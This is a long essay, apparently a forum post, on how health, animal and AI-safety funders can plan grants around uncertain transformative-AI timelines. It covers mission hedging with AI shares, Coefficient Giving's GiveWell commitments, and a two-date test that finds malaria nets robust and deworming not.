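| Sell now and give now | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

Keeping the shares produces more money on average than holding cash, $110 million compared with $100 million, but it saves about a third fewer lives because the shares lose their value when money would save the most lives.

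AI shares should be worth most when AI is advancing quickly and safety work is most urgent, so an AI safety funder that holds them could have more money when it needs it. Investors call this mission hedging. However, a very sudden advance might leave no time to spend the gains, and the shares would give a funder that criticises AI companies a financial interest in their success.

Coefficient Giving addresses that conflict of interest by passing on shares from its charitable investments to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that this is meant to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent. The policy works backwards as a hedge, because the charity will receive the most if AI companies do well and the least if they fail and other health donors become poorer too.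 It is still a gain for health, because the charity pays nothing for the shares. The charity expects no cash from them for some time and has told its donors that their gifts are needed as much as ever.

### Ways to reduce the shared risk

Selling AI shares early is the most direct remedy, but many donors cannot do it. Private companies' shares have few buyers, and employees usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell. Other donors may not want to sell, because people who expect transformative AI soon are likely to think the shares are cheap. The donors most exposed to a disappointment will therefore often be the least willing to protect themselves. In the example, even a donor who sells only half the shares and gives the money away at once saves at least 12,000 lives, three times the worst result from keeping them all.

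Coefficient Giving is relying mainly on spending sooner. In July it called its $1 billion for GiveWell a one-off surge, but it has since extended the increase (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Reid argues that health funders save the most lives by keeping total funding fairly steady, so if other donors will have much more to give in a few years, those who have cash now should spend it first.

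This makes a drop in health funding in 2027 much less likely than it was in July. But a commitment protects grantees only if the funder holds assets safe enough to honour it after a crash. The FTX Future Fund also made commitments, and it could not honour all of them after FTX collapsed. Good Ventures is far better established and its money does not come from fraud, but its assets have fallen sharply before.

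Charities also need time to use the money. By the end of November, Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of the grants GiveWell recommended in 2026, little more than a third of the year's commitment. The new money includes $2 billion for malaria. GiveWell is starting by partnering with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of malaria programmes, partly to create channels that can handle larger sums later. Nick Allardice of GiveDirectly estimates that his charity could use about $1 billion for cash transfers over the next twelve months.

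Spending early also creates a risk. In *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, Fairless (2026) compares the present mood with 2022, when people in EA discussed "megaprojects" to be funded with money that FTX never delivered. Fairless expects some growth in giving, but much less than the largest forecasts. Charities that hire for money that does not arrive will have to dismiss people, and their hurried plans may be poor, so early spending would have moved the damage from one set of years to another.

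Fairless recommends plans that organisations can reverse. A charity can buy extra nets for one campaign, but it cannot open fifty clinics and close them a year later without hurting the people who rely on them. One reader asked how to weigh this against the danger of growing too late if the money does arrive, and Fairless offered no rule beyond reversibility. Another reader pointed out that humanitarian agencies have dealt with sudden surges for decades, for example by releasing funds in stages as a charity shows it can use them.

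Coefficient Giving also wants health funding to depend less on any single donor, including itself. It has invited people to start or expand funds that each tackle one problem, offering up to $10 million to develop an idea and $50 million or more to begin work at scale. It favours funds that could eventually absorb at least $100 million from other donors. These funds would bring more judgement and expertise into the field, but they would not necessarily make its income more secure, because ten donors whose wealth all comes from Anthropic could lose most of it at the same time. A wage earner who gives $2,000 a year or a family with a shipping fortune adds more protection per dollar, because their giving depends much less on AI share prices.

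A health funder could also keep a reserve in government bonds and release it if AI valuations collapse. In the example, money held in cash saves as many lives as money spent today if AI disappoints, but only a third as many if AI does well. So a reserve makes sense mainly for money that charities cannot yet use well, which may be several hundred million dollars in 2026.

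## Which work keeps its value whenever AI arrives

Donors need a hedge only for work whose value depends on when AI arrives. To measure this for a project, they can estimate what it would achieve if transformative AI came in five years and if it came in thirty, then divide the smaller estimate by the larger. If the result is above a half, the project is timeline-robust, meaning it keeps most of its value either way.

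The table gives rough results for several kinds of work. It leaves out anything a project achieves after transformative AI arrives, because nobody can predict what an aid programme or a company's promise would be worth by then. The one exception is that if a project has already saved people's lives, the table counts all the years they go on to live.

| Work | When the benefit comes | Timeline-robust? |
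|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | Over about 3 years | Yes |
| Childhood vaccines | Mostly before the child turns five | Yes |
| Deworming pills | From 8 to 48 years after treatment | No |
| Cage-free campaigns | From months to years after a company's promise, then for as long as the promise matters | Only if the change would soon have come anyway |
| Cultivated meat | After many years | No |
| Early warning of pandemics | Once the system is running | Probably |
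| Germicidal light and air filters in buildings | After years of installation | Probably not |
| Training students for AI safety | From about 3 years after they start | No |

### Nets and vaccines

A malaria net lasts about three years, so one that a family receives in 2027 will protect them until about 2030. The net will still have been worth providing if AI then finds a way to eradicate malaria.

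The years of life that a net saves come later, though, and an AI catastrophe could cut them short. Suppose a child would live for another 60 years, and let q be the chance that AI kills everyone when it arrives. The child can then expect to live

60 − 55q years if AI comes in five years, or 60 − 30q years if it comes in thirty.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years. If q is 10%, the two results are 54.5 and 57 years, and the smaller is 96% of the larger. Nets would fail the test only if q were above 75%.

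Vaccines that prevent deaths in early childhood do about as well. The charity reviewer SoGive notes that GiveWell discounts the future deaths it expects New Incentives, which pays Nigerian caregivers small sums to have their babies vaccinated, to prevent by only 0.5% a year. A vaccine against a cancer that develops in middle age would not keep its value if AI arrived soon, because the deaths it prevents are decades away.

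Some programmes work even faster. Coefficient Giving has provided $6.3 million to give infants in Burkina Faso the antibiotic azithromycin twice a year. In a large trial, mass treatment with azithromycin reduced child deaths by about 14%.

GiveWell also credits its top charities with raising what children earn as adults, and that benefit depends on timelines. In a forum reply to Daniel Kokotajlo, GiveWell considered discounting future income by 10% for each year of waiting, instead of 4%. This would lower its estimates for all four top charities, but GiveWell did not expect to change its recommendations.

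### Deworming in numbers

Deworming pills kill parasitic worms that infect hundreds of millions of people, and treatment costs about $0.50 per person. According to GiveWell's *Combination Deworming* (2013), the infections rarely kill, and treatment probably does little for children's health in the short term, adding about 0.1 kg to their weight. The main reason to pay for treatment is that treated children may earn more as adults.

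That hope rests mostly on one experiment in Kenya, whose researchers surveyed participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, describes how GiveWell turned the surveys into an estimate:

1. On average, the surveys found that treatment raised income and spending by about 10%.
2. GiveWell counts only 13% of this effect, because good evidence is scarce and it would have expected a gain of about 1%. That leaves about 1.4%.
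3. The gain begins eight years after treatment, when the children start work, and lasts 40 years.
4. GiveWell discounts the extra income by 4% a year.

If the gain stops counting k years after it begins, the share of the benefit that remains is

(1 − 1.04⁻ᵏ) ÷ (1 − 1.04⁻⁴⁰)

| AI arrives | Years of extra income before then | Share that remains, no discounting | Share that remains, 4% discount rate |
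|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years after treatment | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years after | 7 | 18% | 30% |
| 30 years after | 22 | 55% | 73% |

If the income gains stop counting at year 15, about 30% of the benefit remains. If AI comes in five years, only the small effect on health remains.

GiveWell (2020) attributes 1.4 percentage points of the 4% discount rate to events that could wipe out the expected benefits, such as a catastrophe, political instability or a major change in the economy. Once we assume a date for AI's arrival, including those points partly counts the same risk twice. Leaving them out lowers the 30% to 26%.

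For someone with Ord's forecast, which gives transformative AI about a 4.4% chance of arriving each year, 1.4% is too low. (SoGive's own estimate for catastrophic risks was 2.3%.) Replacing that part of the discount rate with 4.4% would raise the whole rate to 7% and cut the value of deworming by about 45%. For health benefits, Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* recommends using only this part of the rate, which would also be a reasonable way to include AI in the estimates for nets.

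The gains might also fade. Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* calculates from the same surveys that the gains shrink by 12% a year, which would reduce the 40-year total by 60%. Cohen gives this reading half the weight, partly because the surveys are noisy and measured income in different ways, and cuts GiveWell's estimate by 10%. If the gains fade at 12% a year, 59% of the undiscounted total comes before year 15. Fading would therefore make deworming's value depend less on when AI arrives, but it would also reduce that value, so donors should not treat robustness to AI timelines as a measure of quality.

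Counting the extra income as worthless once AI arrives may be too pessimistic. If AI makes everyone rich, or makes human labour worthless, a 1.4% gain in earnings will hardly matter. But if most of the benefits go to rich countries, while Kenyans keep working for low wages, the gain could matter as much as it does now.

### How quickly animal programmes pay off

Campaigns for farm animals can take years to change an animal's life even after they win. Hazo's *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* describes the delays. American beef cattle are 18 to 22 months old at slaughter, so farmers have already bred most of the cattle that people will eat over that period, and someone who gives up beef today may not affect the number of cattle until later. A cage-free promise may require farmers to spend months or years rebuilding their barns. But a machine that stuns animals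 before slaughter can help as soon as it is installed.

Switching to chickens that suffer less because they grow more slowly seemed likely to take longest, since breeders must first build up several generations of parent birds. A reader who works on these campaigns replied that breeders have already done much of this, so expanding now takes a year or two. Farmers can also convert barns quickly if the hens in them are near the end of their lives.

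Cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, has little chance of helping many animals within five years because no factory makes it on an industrial scale. New laws usually take a long time too, although a court order to stop a particular cruel practice can take effect at once.

Whether work passes the two-date test depends on how long its benefits last as well as how soon they start. Suppose a campaign gets hens out of their cages after one year, and the company would have made the change anyway five years later. If AI comes in five years, the hens get four of the five extra cage-free years, or 80%. If the company would otherwise have waited another twenty years, the hens get four of the twenty, or 20%, and the campaign fails the test.

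But the campaign that fails the test is the better one. It does as much good as the other if AI comes in five years and four times as much if AI comes in thirty. The test shows how much of a project's value depends on timelines, which helps in planning a portfolio, but donors should not use it to rank projects.

To rank programmes, donors need to know the value of each, and timelines can change the order. In the discussion of Hazo's essay, one reader compared saving four animals a year indefinitely with saving five a year for ten years. If farming becomes irrelevant in twenty years, the first programme saves more animals, 80 to 50. If it becomes irrelevant in ten, the second saves more, 50 to 40.

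Some estimates for animal campaigns cover a much longer period. In one calculation for Anima International's work in Poland, companies' promises stay relevant for a median of 37 years, or nine after a rough allowance for AI.

### Pandemic defences and AI safety training

The value of some pandemic defences also depends on when AI arrives. A reader of *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a forum essay urging people in every cause to plan for AI, suggested giving more priority to early warning systems and to ways of quickly scaling up the response to an outbreak. Germicidal ultraviolet light and better air filters could make many buildings safer, but installing them widely would probably take too long to help if AI arrives soon.

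Unlike bed nets, early warning systems for pandemics could become more valuable as AI improves, because AI may make pandemics easier to engineer. A system built in 2027 may be useful for fewer years if AI comes soon, but those years will be more dangerous. Early warning is therefore likely to keep its value whenever AI arrives, though nobody has good enough estimates to be sure.

The value of work on AI itself often depends on when AI arrives. A student who spends three years preparing for AI safety work gets two years of useful work if AI arrives in five years and 27 if it arrives in thirty. The difference in value may be smaller than the difference in years, because the last years before AI arrives may matter most and knowledge of today's models will be out of date by the 2050s. Still, training students is mainly a bet on later arrival. Retraining experienced engineers depends less on it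 because it takes only a few months.

Research on how to control a particular AI model could be extremely valuable in 2028 and useless in 2056. Some AI safety researchers argue that work aimed at an early arrival usually transfers well if AI takes longer, and better than long-term work transfers to an early arrival. This is plausible for methods and skills, but less so for anything tied to one company or one kind of model.

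### Three arguments that AI makes other work useless

Some people skip project-by-project estimates because they think AI makes all other work pointless. Rethink Priorities examined this view in July 2025, after often hearing people at an EA conference doubt the value of their work outside AI. It considered three arguments.

In response to the objection that AI will solve problems such as malaria anyway, making charities that work on them unnecessary, Rethink Priorities replied that several years of benefits before then are still worth having, and that inventing a solution is often only part of the job. Excellent HIV drugs exist, for example, but political decisions in the United States have removed much of the money and infrastructure that delivered them. An obedient AI might also do what most people now want, which could mean making factory farms more efficient. The objection would also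 make AI safety work pointless, since an AI that can solve everything can presumably solve AI safety too.

One weak part of this reply was Rethink Priorities' expectation that factories for cultivated meat would take years to build. A reader objected that AI could design simpler processes, newly rich investors could pay for them, and companies could build many plants at once. Someone who replied to the reader conceded that factories would probably not be the main obstacle. Laws, habits and people's dislike of the product might be, and AI's effect on those is much harder to predict.

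Other work can still be worth doing even if AI might destroy us. Only if everyone were about to die would prevention be all that mattered. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people don't abandon all other work because of the risk of nuclear war, which would also ruin most of what they are trying to achieve. Ord put the risk from AI at 10%, a hundred times his estimate for nuclear weapons, but that still leaves a 90% chance that other work will continue to matter. The calculation for nets supports this conclusion.

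One argument is that donors should save their money and start again once things settle, because AI may change the world so much that today's plans will make no sense. Rethink Priorities answered that some knowledge should last, such as what makes a chicken suffer, and that a field which pauses loses its experts. If AI is as likely to help a project as to hinder it, the two effects may also cancel out.

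That last point holds only if the possible gains are as large as the possible losses. If a project will most likely stop mattering, no gain offsets that loss, and the project's expected value falls. The advice to wait still fails for bed nets and vaccines, because children who die in the meantime cannot benefit later.

All three arguments assume that nearly all the value of the future depends on how the arrival of AI goes. Rethink Priorities thought this more believable if AI arrives as a single event than if it spreads unevenly over many years, and cited Russell's failed nuclear forecast as a reason for caution. It added that other work can also help the arrival of AI go well. For instance, countries that cooperate on tracking diseases may find it easier to cooperate in an AI emergency.

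### Judging what AI could solve

Rethink Priorities also proposed a framework for judging how likely AI is to solve a problem without much human help. It comes down to four questions:

- What does success need? It might take a scientific discovery, money, a change in the law, a change in people's attitudes, or all of these together.
- Is AI good at those things? It is already good at some kinds of discovery, but nobody knows whether it will be any good at winning political agreement.
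- Will opponents use AI as well? AI can help to develop malaria drugs, and no industry is trying to keep malaria going. Meat companies, by contrast, will use AI to defend factory farming.
- How soon does the project pay off? A project that finishes before AI changes much has less to fear.

The framework suggests that donors should worry more about funding ten years of laboratory work on a malaria drug than about funding the delivery of nets. Deworming shows why the last question needs separate attention. AI seems unlikely to take over this work, because the pills already exist and AI would not deliver them to schools. But most of the benefit comes so late that AI could make it irrelevant.

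AI can also make a project more valuable. In the discussion of the analysis, Rethink Priorities gave the example of making it harder to buy the ingredients for biological weapons. The main obstacle for an attacker now is not knowing how to make the weapon. If AI removes that obstacle, restricting the ingredients becomes much more important.

### What funders are doing

In June 2026, Coefficient Giving issued a call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* (Mousa, 2026). It offered $10–30 million in total, in grants of up to $10 million usually lasting no more than two years. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth did not focus on the possibility of transformative AI.

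Coefficient Giving wanted proposals for handling changes that would disrupt existing plans but fall well short of a catastrophe. For example, AI might compress decades of medical research into a few years. The bottleneck would then be testing, approving and distributing treatments rather than discovering them, and poor countries could wait a long time for drugs that rich countries already had. AI could also take over the call-centre and software work that poor countries hoped would make them richer, and shrink the wages that their governments tax.

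Its examples of possible grants included:

- research on how estimates of cost-effectiveness should change, such as whether health should count for more relative to income;
- a quarterly count of jobs and earnings in the industries most exposed to AI in poor countries;
- studies of how governments could raise money if fewer people earned wages;
- a new organisation to find faster and cheaper ways of running trials, for instance by using mobile-payment or satellite data.

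Only some of this work keeps its value whenever AI arrives. Cheaper trials would be useful in 2028 or 2056, but a tax plan for a country whose workers have lost their jobs to AI may be of little use for decades if those losses don't happen. Coefficient Giving expects to make different bets for different outcomes, so the programme partly hedges a health portfolio based mostly on the assumption that the world will stay much as it is.

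Conrad (2026) says in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that other funders have done less. Conrad makes grants for alternatives to meat and thinks AGI or transformative AI has at least an even chance of arriving within one to six years. He is about 70% confident that some version of his argument is right. In his field, AI could speed up the science of cultivated meat and leave regulation as the main obstacle, which makes it more valuable to work on regulation now.

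Conrad compares preparing for AI with preparing for the 2024 US election. Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, but global health funders mostly failed to plan for it and then lost USAID. The comparison is a useful warning against ignoring likely events, though AI is harder to prepare for because its arrival date isn't known in advance, as the election's was.

Conrad recommends making more grants that are robust to short timelines, and also looking for projects with an enormous payoff if AI comes soon, perhaps ten to a hundred times a funder's usual standard. These recommendations can conflict because the high-payoff projects are extra bets on short timelines. A funder who already gives heavily to AI safety would stand to lose more from a late arrival by making them.

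### Undercut or outweighed

AI undercuts a project if it makes the project achieve less. Work on AI outweighs a project if the same money would achieve more there, even if the project achieves everything it promised. Rethink Priorities analysed only whether AI undercuts other causes, and a reader objected that this left out the main reason for putting AI first, which is AI's importance.

The objection is right about the choice between AI and health. In the earlier example of a donor with $1 billion, health work was given a value of 6 under short timelines. The calculation for nets suggests that may be too low, but raising it to 9 moves the break-even chance of short timelines only from about 15% to about 16%. How well nets keep their value under short timelines should therefore hardly affect a donor's choice between nets and AI.

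It matters much more to a donor who has already decided to fund health. If nets and deworming would do equal good per dollar in a world where AI never comes, a donor who sees a serious chance of AI within fifteen years should choose nets.

Rethink Priorities doubted that AI work always outweighs everything else, since that also depends on what other donors are funding and what each person is good at. Another reader proposed a milder rule, that AI removes 50–90% of the value of other causes. A single percentage is not much use, because on the estimates here bed nets lose very little of their value if AI comes in five years, while deworming loses nearly all of it.

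### When robust work is second best

A project can be useful whenever AI arrives and still never be the best choice. In this example, which uses invented values, the robust project comes second in both outcomes.

| | AI in 5 years | AI in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent AI safety work | 20 | 2 |
| Slow research | 1 | 16 |
| Robust project | 9 | 9 |

A donor who put 45% of the money into urgent work and 55% into slow research would get about 9.6 whenever AI came, which is more than the robust project would give in either outcome. On these values, a donor who wants a safe result whenever AI comes would do better to combine the two risky projects, and the robust project is not the best choice at any probability of early AI.

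If the robust project were worth 12 in both outcomes, it would have the highest expected value whenever the chance of early arrival was between about 27% and 56%. It would still come second in each outcome. Coming second is therefore no objection in itself, but a robust project has to do better than a mixture of specialised ones. (If returns fall as each project gets more money, a robust project worth 9 could still deserve a share.)

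Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing both the probability of each timeline and the impact that is possible if it happens. Robustness is useful because the donor doesn't need to know the probability precisely. Someone who can't tell whether the chance of early AI is 30% or 55% can choose the project worth 12 whether AI arrives early or late.

### Calling existing work robust

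People may also use the idea to justify whatever they were already doing. One reader of Rethink Priorities' analysis worried that people would make small changes to their plans and ask whether the work was still useful, when they should ask whether they could do far more good elsewhere. The reader thought it would be surprising if the most important causes were much the same under short and long timelines.

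A reader challenged Conrad in a similar way, finding it strange that anyone could move so far towards short timelines without reconsidering whether to change fields. Conrad agreed, and had been thinking about it for months. He argued that most health and animal grantmakers are better at their current jobs than they would be at AI grantmaking, but admitted that adjusting his plans might still be a form of denial.

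The two-date test gives some protection against this, because familiar programmes can fail it. Deworming, for years one of the movement's best-known causes, fails it badly. Before deciding on a grant, a funder could write down both estimates and the best alternative use of the money, and later publish how much money had moved as a result. Coefficient Giving's call for proposals would move at most $30 million, about 3% of what it committed to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026.
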